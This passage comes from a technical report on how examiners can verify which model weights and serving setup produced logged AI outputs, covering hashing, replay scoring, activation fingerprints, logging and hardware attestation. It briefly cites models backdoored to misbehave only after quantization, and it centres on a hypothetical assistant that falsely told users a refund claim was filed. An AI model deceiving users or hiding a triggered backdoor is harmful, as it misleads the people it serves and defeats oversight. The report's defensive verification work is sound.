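| Output | 4 × 10 + 5 × 1 = 45 | 5 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 45 |
| Numbers as stored in the file | 1, 2, 3, −1, 10, 1 | 3, −1, 1, 2, 1, 10 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so no behavioural test could tell them apart. But their files contain different bytes, so their hashes differ.

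The swap also makes the expert's labels wrong for the copy. Suppose the expert studied the original and reported that neuron 2 signals a false statement whenever its activation exceeds 4.5. For the input (2, 1), neuron 2 has an activation of 5, so the rule flags a false statement. Another expert who applies the same rule to the swapped copy reads 4 and flags nothing. The first expert's finding holds for both networks, but in the copy it applies to neuron 1. A probe or sparse autoencoder trained on the original would need the same translation before it could be used on the copy.

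Rescaling causes a similar problem. If someone doubles neuron 1's incoming weights to (2, 4) and halves its outgoing weight to 5, its activation rises from 4 to 8 but it still contributes 40 to the output. A threshold set on the original model would no longer be right. Some quantization methods rescale weights on purpose to reduce rounding errors, so this kind of difference doesn't necessarily indicate bad faith.

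In large networks, reordering can also alter the last digits of a result, because computers round after each addition. Outputs may then agree closely without being bit-identical.

An expert who has both files can usually undo a reordering of neurons by matching those with the same incoming weights. This is much harder if only the original file's hash survives, because a layer of 1,000 hidden neurons has 1,000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits, and the expert cannot try them all. The provider would have to supply the original order, unless the commitment covered a version with the neurons sorted by an agreed rule.

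### What a match and a mismatch prove

If two SHA-256 hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. An analysis of the examined copy therefore also applies to the preserved copy and to whatever file somebody hashed on the earlier date, provided the hashes match. A match does not show who trained the model or whether any server ran it.

A hash mismatch proves only that the two files differ. The difference could be a line of descriptive text, a rearranged layer or an entirely different model, and the hashes look equally unrelated in each case. A regulator should not treat a mismatch as proof that the model was swapped, but the provider should be able to explain it. If the provider says it only changed the file format, the expert can test that by comparing the tensors in the two files.

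Quantized files are likely to cause the most trouble, but a deterministic conversion recipe can connect an 8-bit file to its 16-bit master. The recipe has to record everything that affects the result:

- the hash of the source file
- the conversion program, with its version and its own hash
- the method and all its settings
- any sample data that the method uses to choose its rounding
- any random seed, and the hardware if that changes the arithmetic

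The expert then runs the recipe on the master and hashes the result. If the hash matches the one the provider recorded when it deployed the 8-bit file, the expert has rebuilt that file exactly and can analyse it, even if the provider has deleted every copy.

Sharif's draft includes a signed conversion record that lists the source hash, the method, the hash of the quantized file, and the name and hash of the conversion tool. It also gives the rounding error for each layer so that a verifier can look for abnormal changes. The record has no field for sample data or a random seed, so someone who followed it could fail to reproduce an honest conversion. Tinfoil's packaging tool downloads a specified version of a public model, checks the files and arranges them in a fixed way, so anyone who repeats the process should get the same root hash. If a conversion can't be repeated exactly, the party that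 performs it can at least sign the new file and refer to the signature on the old one, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. This documents the new file's descent from the old one, but a verifier has to trust the party that signed it.

An exact reproduction shows that this master produces the deployed file, but not that it is the only one that could. Quantization rounds the weights, so two slightly different masters can yield the same quantized file. If a method rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, 0.52 and 0.54 both become 0.5.

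The match also doesn't mean that the master and the quantized file behave alike. Sharif cites research in which attackers built models that looked harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. Only further tests can show whether a particular finding still holds after a change of precision.

### Committing to the serving configuration

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Willison (2024) quotes the reply from Anthropic's Jason Clinton: "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded". A commitment to the weights could have confirmed that claim, but it would not have caught the problems Anthropic had the following year.

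In August and early September 2025, three bugs intermittently degraded Claude's answers. Anthropic's technical account, McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), traces all of them to the systems around the model:

- **Routing.** From August 5, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version with a longer context window. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in load balancing on August 29 made it worse, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
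- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model then occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.
- **A compiler bug.** A change to the code that picks each token exposed a hidden fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions. The software sometimes dropped the most probable token from consideration. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and thought that it had probably reached some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests too.

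Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of hardware. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's assurance of "strict equivalence standards for model implementations" across them, but the three bugs affected the platforms differently. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, and the two bugs on TPU servers did not affect other companies' platforms. An examiner would therefore need to know which service handled a disputed message, and ideally which server.

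The provider's first explanation may also be incomplete. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two bugs in its September 9 entry. An update on September 12 adds Opus 3 to the models that the second bug affected, and the technical account of September 17 describes three bugs.

Each bug would have created a different problem for an interpretability examiner. The compiler bug acted after the model had computed its probabilities. An examiner who fed the recorded answer back through the right weights should therefore get the right activations, but some recorded tokens would look improbable, as if another model had written them. The misconfigured servers calculated the probabilities incorrectly, and a rerun on a correctly configured server would not reproduce the error. The misrouted messages ran under a different configuration from the one the model's name implied.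 Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault could affect most of a conversation.

Rebuilding the original software might not be enough either. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. McAllister reports that the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. An examiner's recording tools add operations, which might make such a bug disappear.

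A manifest for disputes therefore has to commit to the serving configuration as well as the weights. OpenSSF Model Signing covers configuration files and the tokenizer, but a manifest for a hosted service has to cover more.

| Entry in the manifest | Why an examiner needs it |
|---|---|
| Root hash of the weights as served, and their precision | A 16-bit master may differ from the file on the servers |
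| Tokenizer, and the template that arranges a conversation into one input | Both determine the exact tokens that the model receives |
| Hashes of the serving software and compiler, and the type of chip | The 2025 compiler bug affected only some platforms |
| Sampling method and settings | These explain why the software picked an unlikely token |
| System prompt and default reasoning effort | Anthropic changed both in Claude Code in 2026 without changing the weights |
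| Rules for shortening or deleting earlier text | The Claude Code bug of March 2026 removed the model's earlier reasoning |
| Routing rules, and every model and server group they can select | One conversation can pass through several models |
| Versions of tools and searchable documents | Their contents enter the model's input |
| Start and end times | The provider may change any entry while keeping the product name |

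The provider hashes each entry, first adding a random value to short or secret ones, and combines the hashes into a single root. Whenever an entry changes, it deposits the new root with a date. In a dispute, it can then show the regulator the March system prompt and prove that the prompt belongs to the March manifest, without revealing the other entries.

A manifest describes what the provider intended to run. Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers by mistake, so a manifest that named only the standard configuration would have been wrong for those requests. Each server should therefore compute a manifest's hash from what it has actually loaded and record it in the log of every response.

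Sharif proposes a similar scheme in which each server would sign every answer together with a hash of the input, a hash of the deployed weights, the time and a sequence number, and would refer to a signed record of the deployment. That record identifies the weights and the hardware but has no field for the system prompt, the sampling settings or the routing rules, so it would need more entries to cover the failures above. The signatures would let a customer hold an honest provider to its records, but the provider's own software would produce them, so a dishonest provider could load one set of weights and sign the hash of another.

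## Replaying logged outputs to identify the weights that produced them

A dishonest provider can sign a false record of which weights its servers loaded. The text those servers produced is harder to fake, because the weights influenced every token of it. In a replay, an examiner feeds a logged conversation through a trusted copy of the model and checks whether that copy would have chosen the same tokens. If the June file would have chosen the tokens in the March conversations, that is evidence that the file matches the deployed model, even if nobody deposited a hash in March. But even rerunning the right weights often gives a different answer, so the examiner has to know how much disagreement is normal.

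### Why the same weights give different answers

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A large model does billions of additions for every token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 engineering post from Thinking Machines, attributes most of the variation in a model's outputs for the same prompt to batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. Kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the chip, divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a user's answer can depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. Engineers often attribute the variation instead to a GPU's many cores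 finishing their work in an unpredictable order. The post argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, since a GPU that repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gets identical bits each time.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reached a similar conclusion by experiment. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the chip type, software, quantization format, division of work between chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions were some integer-quantized models, whose kernels add numbers in whatever order the cores finish. In these tests, the number of other users' requests could change the output, but their content never did.

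Different chips also round differently, because they add different numbers of products in one step and use different approximations for functions such as exponentials. Software affects the output at least as much. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) changed only the software that computes attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones), and the output text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. Cankaya ranks numerical precision as the largest source of difference, followed by the attention software, the chip type, and then batch size and other factors.

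Expert routing can add to the problem. Many large models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. If the serving software limits how many tokens an expert can take, other users' tokens may determine which experts process a given token. Replays can still work, since several models of this kind gave identical results in Cankaya's repeated runs.

These tiny rounding differences can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, and everything the model writes afterwards builds on the different token. Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under greedy sampling, which always picks the most probable token, and got 80 distinct answers. The most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which was "Queens, New York" in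 992 answers and "New York City" in eight.

Thinking Machines also wrote batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these, all 1,000 answers were identical, but processing was slower. A smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 short requests. Two popular serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted the approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). *CoRun* (2026) pads batches so that the chip always works on the same shapes. In its tests on three models, 32 prompts gave the same tokens and probabilities whether they ran alone or in a batch of 32.

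These methods remove the effect of batch size, but a different chip or software version may still round differently. A provider that did not use them in March also cannot apply them to the March conversations later.

### Scoring each logged token

Since an honest replay may not match exactly, an examiner needs a measure of how badly it fails to match. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose one called Token-DiFR. It requires the weights, the exact input, the logged answer, the sampling settings and the seed, which is the number that starts the random-number generator. It works as follows:

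1. The verifier feeds the prompt and the logged answer through the trusted copy in one pass. At each position this gives a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token. The logged tokens stay in place throughout, so a disagreement at one position does not derail the later ones.
2. The verifier regenerates the random noise from the seed. Many serving programs sample by drawing a random number for each token from a Gumbel distribution, multiplying it by the temperature and adding it to the logit. The same seed always gives the same noise.
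3. The token with the highest total is the one the trusted copy would have picked.
4. The verifier subtracts the logged token's total from that highest total. The difference, or margin, is zero if the tokens agree.
5. The verifier caps very large margins so that a few freak tokens cannot dominate the result.
6. The verifier averages the capped margins over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

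As a formula, the score of one token is

$$s = \min\Big(\big(\ell[\hat t] + T g[\hat t]\big) - \big(\ell[t^*] + T g[t^*]\big),\ \Delta_{\max}\Big)$$

where ℓ stands for the verifier's logits, *T* for the temperature, *g* for the noise, *t̂* for the verifier's token, *t*\* for the logged token and Δ<sub>max</sub> for the cap.

Suppose the assistant in the refund dispute had written "I have" and was about to choose the next word at a temperature of 1. The numbers below are invented.

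| Candidate | Logit | Noise | Total | Margin if the log contains this word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| filed | 6.00 | 0.10 | 6.10 | 0 |
| submitted | 5.50 | 0.58 | 6.08 | 0.02 |
| started | 3.20 | 0.40 | 3.60 | 2.50 |

The verifier's token is "filed". If the logged token is "submitted", the margin is only 0.02, which rounding on another chip could easily explain. The margin for "started" is 2.50, which is much harder to explain by rounding. Sampling settings often exclude unlikely tokens. If the log contains one of these excluded tokens, the margin is infinite and the verifier records the cap instead.

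One odd token proves little, even if it raises an answer's average margin. Suppose a 200-token answer contained one margin of 0.02, one of 2.50 and 198 exact matches. Its average would be 0.0126. In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Llama 3.1 8B, with excluded tokens left out, the average margin rounded to 0.00 for honest runs, 0.04 for a 4-bit version and 0.51 for the wrong seed. The hypothetical answer's average falls between those of the honest runs and the 4-bit version, almost entirely because of the token with the 2.50 margin.

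To set the threshold, the verifier generates new text on trusted hardware and scores it in the same way to measure how high the average scores of honest batches can be. The verifier might choose a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest batches. The verifier also has to decide which chips and software count as honest, and a broader list makes real differences harder to detect. In a legal dispute, the parties should agree on that list before anyone scores the disputed text, because either side could otherwise choose a list that favors it.

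### How well the scores separate right from wrong

Karvonen and colleagues tested three models on 2,000 prompts, with up to 512 tokens per answer. They ran each model honestly on different GPUs and software, then introduced one fault at a time. The table gives results for the hardest of the three, Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each figure is an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen faulty batch scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

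| Tokens scored | Weights at 4 bits | Cache at 8 bits | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.867 | 0.695 | 0.983 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.922 | 1.000 | 0.556 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.702 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.769 |

The cache holds saved results for earlier tokens, which some providers compress to save memory.

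The method detects 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from 300 tokens, about the length of one full answer. The AUC restricted to thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of honest batches is probably more relevant to a court. It is 0.977 at 300 tokens and reaches 1.000 at 1,000 tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues say that over 98% of tokens match exactly between an honest provider and the verifier. But in their own data for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the rate was 97% when the provider used an older GPU type and 95% when it used different serving software. Match rates can also be high when the seed or weights are wrong. The same model matched on 85% of tokens with the wrong seed, because many tokens are so predictable that the noise makes no difference. It matched on 93% with 4-bit weights, so an expert who testified that "93% of the tokens matched" could be describing the wrong weights.

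Small temperature changes are the hardest to detect. When the honest runs came from several GPU types, even 10,000 tokens were not enough to reliably detect a temperature of 1.1. The test also missed a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider, it could detect even the smallest faults from a few thousand tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large margins also exposed the bug.

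Temperature matters less to an interpretability examiner than to a customer, because it doesn't affect the activations once the tokens are fixed. Compressing the cache does change them, and the test reliably detects this compression with enough text.

A more serious gap for identity disputes is that none of the faults was a fine-tuned variant of the honest model. The provider in the refund dispute may have changed its weights only slightly in April, and these results don't show how many tokens it would take to tell the March weights from the April ones.

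A provider can also score poorly while running the right weights. Karvonen and colleagues tested five commercial services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, using greedy sampling, which needs no seed. Groq's scores were consistent with the near-16-bit service it advertised, and SiliconFlow's with its advertised 8-bit version. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of their divergence. An examiner who replays the right weights with the wrong template could wrongly conclude that the provider swapped the model.

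If nobody kept the seed, the verifier can still measure how improbable the logged text is under the trusted copy. For faults such as quantization, this takes roughly 5 to 10 times as much text as a check that uses the seed, and it is easier to cheat. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted a degraded model's temperature until the average improbability of its text matched that of the correct model's text, and detection by this method fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR, which uses the seed, still detected the degraded model.

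### Fingerprints of the activations

Two slightly different computations usually pick the same token, so tokens provide little information about small numerical differences. A provider can give the verifier more evidence by saving a compressed record of the activations when it generates the answer. The verifier later recomputes the activations and compares them with the record.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves the largest values in the model's last layer, because rounding disturbs large values less than small ones. It encodes their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, whereas the full last-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B would take 262 kilobytes. Checking can be up to 100 times faster than generating the answer, because the verifier processes all the tokens at once. In the paper's tests, the method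 detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold missed subtler changes such as quantization. The saved values still seem to contain enough information to detect quantization, since a classifier calibrated for each model could use them to recognise 4-bit weights from a few tokens.

Activation-DiFR, from the same paper as Token-DiFR, multiplies the activations *a* by a random matrix *P* that both sides generate from a shared seed. The result is a short list of numbers, often between 2 and 32 of them, in place of several thousand. The verifier does the same with its own activations *â* and measures the distance

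$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat a \rVert_2$$

Random projections of this kind roughly preserve distances, so a small *d* means that the full activations were probably close too. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, compared with 300 for Token-DiFR. Sixteen tokens exposed the compressed cache. The storage needed to detect a compressed cache with an AUC of at least 0.999 depends on the hardware:

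| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same GPU type on both sides | 0.31 bytes per token | 0.63 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same GPU type on both sides | 0.28 bytes per token | 0.56 bytes per token |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different GPU types | 7.25 bytes per token | 32 bytes per token |

Neither kind of fingerprint shows that the model generated the text. Anyone can take text from any source, run it through the model the provider claims to have used, and save the resulting activations, which will pass the check. Karvonen and colleagues call this proof of "reconstructability" rather than proof of generation. They note that a provider trying to save money gains little by doing this, because it still has to run the expensive model. That is less reassuring in a lawsuit, where a provider facing a large fine would have good reason to run a few thousand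 old conversations through a better-behaved checkpoint and present the fingerprints as if they dated from March. Fingerprints therefore need independent proof of when they were made at least as much as hashes of the weights do.

Token-DiFR checks whether the tokens fit both the weights and the noise from the seed. Text written by another model will usually fail because it contains tokens that the noise does not favour. For a short answer, however, a provider that could choose the seed afterwards might try many seeds until one happened to fit. The customer should therefore supply the seed, or the provider should commit to it before seeing the request.

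### What the log has to contain

The manifest of the serving configuration covers everything that stays the same between requests. A replay also needs a record of each response.

| Entry for each response | Use in a replay |
|---|---|
| Every input token, including the system prompt, retrieved text and tool results | A missing or altered token changes the activations at every later position |
| Every output token, including hidden reasoning | The same text can often be split into tokens in several ways, so a transcript is not enough |
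| Seed, temperature and other sampling settings | The verifier needs them to regenerate the noise and the choice of token |
| Identifier of the manifest in force, and of the server | These connect the response to particular weights and software |
| Batch size at each step, and any reuse of cached results | Both can change the rounding |
| A fingerprint of the activations | It allows a sensitive check on a short answer |
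| Time and sequence number | Gaps in the sequence reveal missing entries |

Some providers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the main model accepts or rejects them. The log must then also record how the software arrived at each token. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a way to score text generated this way but have not tested it.

An agent that uses tools needs a fuller record, because the tools may respond differently by the time of the replay. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) records every unpredictable input, along with the model's own outputs, so that the rest of the software can run again from the record. In the refund dispute, the log should include the refund system's responses to the assistant in March, because querying that system again in June could return a different answer or file a real claim.

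The logs take little storage. Cankaya cites an average of about 5,400 input tokens and 600 output tokens per request on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. At four bytes per token, each request takes about 24 kilobytes. Recording the batch size for each output token would add about 2 kilobytes. Privacy is probably the greater obstacle, since the log contains everything the users wrote.

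### Exact replay from a complete log

If the log is complete enough, the examiner may not need a threshold. Cankaya found that an exact replay requires knowing five things: the chip type, the weights in the precision the server used, how the work was divided between chips, the software versions including any custom kernels, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The provider doesn't need special settings that slow its servers, as long as none of its kernels adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

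The examiner may not need the same chips that produced the outputs. Cankaya wrote software for ordinary processors that imitates how several types of NVIDIA GPU round. In one test on a 4,000-token input to the small model Qwen3-4B, it predicted all 71 million intermediate values in an attention block to the last bit. This could help in a case that reaches court years after the provider has scrapped its servers.

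By Cankaya's formula, one 6,000-token exchange with a model that uses 100 billion weights per token takes about 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations. A large server processor would need just over a minute, or at least 12 minutes if imitating a GPU makes the work ten times slower, the minimum Cankaya allows for. Replaying a few hundred disputed conversations would be practical.

An exact match is much stronger evidence than a good average score. Rounding errors depend on the whole computation, so a hash of one activation near the end of a long conversation works as a fingerprint of the weights, input, chip and software together. If a provider quietly changed any of these in a way that affected the numbers, the hash would be different.

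So far, the emulator covers only NVIDIA chips and models that don't use a mixture of experts, although Cankaya expects the approach to extend to AMD chips and mixture-of-experts models. Some providers, including Anthropic, also serve the same model on several kinds of hardware. For now, an examiner of a large commercial model would be more likely to borrow matching hardware than to emulate it.

### Who writes the log

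A provider that wanted to hide something could edit its log before handing it over. A hash chain makes later edits visible. Each entry *e* gets a hash that also covers the hash of the previous entry:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here *H* is the hash function, and the bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. If someone changes an entry from March 12, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it.

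The chain is of little use if the provider holds the only copy, because the provider could change an entry and recalculate millions of later hashes in seconds. The provider therefore has to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals, such as every hour. Then the only entries it can rewrite undetected are those added since the last deposit. The provider can still delete users' data without breaking the chain if each link contains only a hash of the conversation mixed with a random value. It deletes the conversation and the random value and leaves the link in place.

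A hash chain protects the provider's records from later changes, even if they were false when written. The provider could leave a conversation out from the start, or record that the full model answered when a cheaper one did. Replay is a partial remedy, because the output logged in a false entry still has to be consistent with the weights the entry names. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses replay in a scheme where the provider computes all the hashes itself. The client reruns parts of the computation inside protected hardware and compares the results, so it can detect a false record if it checks the affected part.

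The examiner also needs some evidence from a source other than the provider. The most obvious is users' copies of their conversations. If a user's saved transcript records that the assistant had filed a refund claim and the log contradicts this, the log is wrong or the transcript is forged. However, users cannot confirm the system prompt or the hidden reasoning.

For international agreements on AI, researchers have proposed recording devices outside the provider's control. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures all traffic between a data centre and the outside world and gives inspectors only hashes of it. The provider later supplies the matching text to a secure cluster, where the inspectors can test it without reading it. Such a device would record what the assistant told users, but not a system prompt that the provider's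 software adds inside the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers tamper-evident taps closer to the chips, which would log random samples of inputs and outputs. These taps would reveal more but be more intrusive and harder to install.

Customers cannot arrange much of this alone. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for hosted models and found that customers could not adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without its cooperation. Customers also depend on the provider for seeds and hidden prompts. Unless a contract or regulator requires the provider to keep them, an examiner will often have to work without them.

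### When two replays disagree

Experts hired by opposing sides may get different activations from the same weights and input, and a judge cannot rerun a large model to see who is right. Refereed delegation, a method from computer science, narrows such a disagreement to a step small enough for a referee to check.

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, adapted it to neural networks. They describe it for training and say that it extends to running a finished model. For a disputed conversation it would work roughly like this:

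1. Each expert runs the conversation and hashes the state of the computation after every token.
2. The referee compares the two lists of hashes and finds the first token at which they differ.
3. For that token, each expert hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation in the network, such as each matrix multiplication.
4. The referee finds the first operation for which the experts agree on the inputs but not on the output.
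5. The referee performs that one operation and rejects the expert whose output is wrong.

The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. If at least one expert is honest, the honest result wins. The method requires honest computers to produce identical results down to the bit, so Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order of additions on all hardware. The software made a small Llama model about 60% slower on one type of GPU. *EigenAI* (2026) also requires exact reproduction, because the referee could not otherwise tell an honest rounding difference from a dishonest answer.

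*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by allowing each operation a margin of error. The margin is based on measurements of how much the results of honest runs differ across GPUs for each type of operation, and the two sides dispute only larger differences. Each round divides the disputed part of the network into several pieces and keeps the first piece whose results fall outside the margin. With ten pieces per round, three rounds narrow 1,000 operations to one. The referee can then check that operation against a mathematical limit on rounding error, or ask a small committee to rerun it and vote.

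The measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the mathematical limits. Yao and colleagues never managed to change a model's output while staying within the measured tolerances, but up to 2.4% of their attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded against the mathematical limits alone. The system added only 0.3% to the time an answer took. It ran the models at 32-bit precision, whereas commercial services usually use 16 bits or fewer. The tolerances would need to be measured again for those services.

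Both methods assume that the two sides already agree on the weights and the input. They could show that the regulator's expert loaded the June file incorrectly or that the provider's expert altered a calculation, but not that the June file was the model that ran in March.

### Replaying the March conversations

In the refund dispute, the regulator's expert would first compare the provider's log with transcripts from users. The expert would then load the June weights, using the precision and software that the manifest lists for March, and score the logged tokens. The expert should also score the same tokens with every other plausible candidate, such as the April weights, the 16-bit master and any 4-bit conversion. If the June file fits clearly better than the April weights, that is more informative than a good score for the June file alone.

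A logged output may be too short to test reliably without activation fingerprints. A sentence assuring someone that their claim is on its way, for example, may be only 30 tokens long. The expert can use the whole conversation, or pool conversations from many users. Forty conversations with 150 tokens of answers each would give 6,000 tokens. But a good average match across the pool doesn't show that the same model produced every conversation, since a router could have sent a few of them to another model. If the provider's logs identify the server for each message, the expert can at least group the messages by server.

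A bad replay score, like a hash mismatch, would not by itself prove that the weights had been swapped. A missing system prompt, an old template or a fault in the serving software, such as the compiler bug that Anthropic found in 2025, could also cause one. The expert would first have to rule these out by correcting each suspected error and running the replay again.

The pass that produces the logits also computes the activations at every position, so the expert can save them during the replay. If the score is good, the expert can apply the probe to the activations from the refund assurances without running the model again. In that case, the replay supports two of the three links: that the preserved weights match the deployed ones, and that the activations correspond to the disputed run.

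The regenerated activations may differ slightly from the originals if the log is not complete enough for an exact replay. In one of Cankaya's comparisons, a major update to NVIDIA's software changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%. A probe reading far above its threshold would probably stay above it after such a change, but one barely above it might not. The expert should repeat the analysis with a few different chips, software versions and batch sizes and report the range of probe readings. If the probe fires on the refund assurances in some of these runs but not in others, the regulator should not base its case on the probe.

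## Hardware attestation and zero-knowledge proofs of which model ran

A replay requires an honestly kept log and an examiner who holds the weights. Two other methods produce evidence that a regulator can check without the weights. In hardware attestation, a chip signs a statement about the software it has loaded. In a zero-knowledge proof of inference, the provider proves mathematically that a particular set of weights produces the recorded answer. Companies already sell attested hosting, which can be cheap to run, but the customer has to trust the chip maker. Zero-knowledge proofs don't require that trust, but producing them takes far more computing power than generating the answers they cover.

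### What the chip signs

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, shields a running program from everything else on the same machine. The chip encrypts the program's memory, so neither the cloud company nor an engineer with administrator rights should be able to read or alter it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) likens an enclave to a small encrypted computer inside a larger one.

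When the enclave starts, the chip computes hashes, called measurements, of the firmware and software it loads. The chip signs a report of these measurements with a secret key that software cannot extract. The signed report can also include a little data chosen by the program inside the enclave, such as an encryption key. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compare the measurements with those of software they have inspected.

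Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, a page about the company's own hosting product, describes reports from both the main processor and the GPU. The reports show that the hardware is genuine, that debugging is off, and that the machine loaded the expected firmware, kernel, serving software and GPU driver. Cohere says it publishes the code and that anyone can rebuild it to confirm the measurements. The page does not list the model's weights among the measured items.

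A provider could present an old report, so the verifier needs proof that the report is new. On AMD processors, Cohere's software on the customer's machine sends a random number that the new report must incorporate. On Intel processors, an Intel service checks the report and issues a signed token that expires within minutes. A saved token can still be evidence after it expires. Intel's token is a statement by a third party, whereas on AMD machines the customer's software signs only a record of its own check. A customer who may need to persuade a court should therefore also keep the chip's raw report.

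### Weights load after the measurement

An ordinary attestation report describes the machine at launch, but the serving software reads the weights from disk after the chip has finished measuring. A provider could therefore obtain a genuine report for approved software and then load any weights.

Tinfoil, in an account of its own product, describes a way to close this gap:

1. Before launch, a packaging tool computes the Merkle root of a disk image that holds the weights and configuration files.
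2. The operator puts the root into the kernel's startup options. The chip measures those options, so a different root would produce a different report.
3. Whenever the serving software reads a block from the disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root.
4. If the block does not match, the read fails.

The attestation report shows that the machine will read only the expected weights from the disk, though the chip never measures the weights themselves. Checking a signature only once, before loading, would be weaker because someone who controls the host could change the disk between the check and the read. Tinfoil reports that loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with checks on every read, but the checks add no delay once the weights are in GPU memory.

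The method also works for secret weights, since customers see only the root. In the refund dispute, a new root in April would have revealed the update even though the product name stayed the same. The regulator could package the June file in the same way and compare its root with the one in a March report.

A system prompt that another machine adds to each request would not be in the disk image, so the root would not cover it. Software inside the enclave could also fetch a second model over the network. The measurements identify the software, but someone has to read its code to rule this out.

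### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues designed an audit for parties who do not trust one another. The provider keeps its weights secret, the auditor keeps its test questions secret from the provider, and both use a cloud company they do not trust. The design assumes that some attackers can intercept or forge network traffic, and that others have physical or administrator access and can copy memory, return the machine to an earlier state, or watch side channels (traces such as timing that leak secrets). It does not cover attacks that only shut the service down.

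The audit has three stages:

1. **Preparation.** This stage is optional. An enclave creates an encryption key and includes it in a signed report. The provider checks the report and uses the key to send its model. The enclave quantizes the model, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave receives the encrypted model from the provider and the encrypted test code and data from the auditor. It runs the tests in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can tamper with the measurements, and releases one overall result. A signed statement in a public log connects the result to the hashes of the model, code and data.
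3. **Use.** Another enclave loads the model for the public and stops if the hash is wrong. With each answer it returns a signed statement that covers the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The preparation stage would help with quantized files because the signed statement records the conversion, so nobody has to repeat it. In the paper's pseudocode for the second stage, the chip signs the hashes of the model and the tests but not the result, although according to the text the statement binds all three. In a system built for legal use, the chip should sign the result too.

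The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, quantized to 4 bits, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared it with the same model running elsewhere.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Four processor cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU at 16 bits, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

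The paper puts the cost at 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure is for ordinary processors outside an enclave. At the paper's prices, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU.

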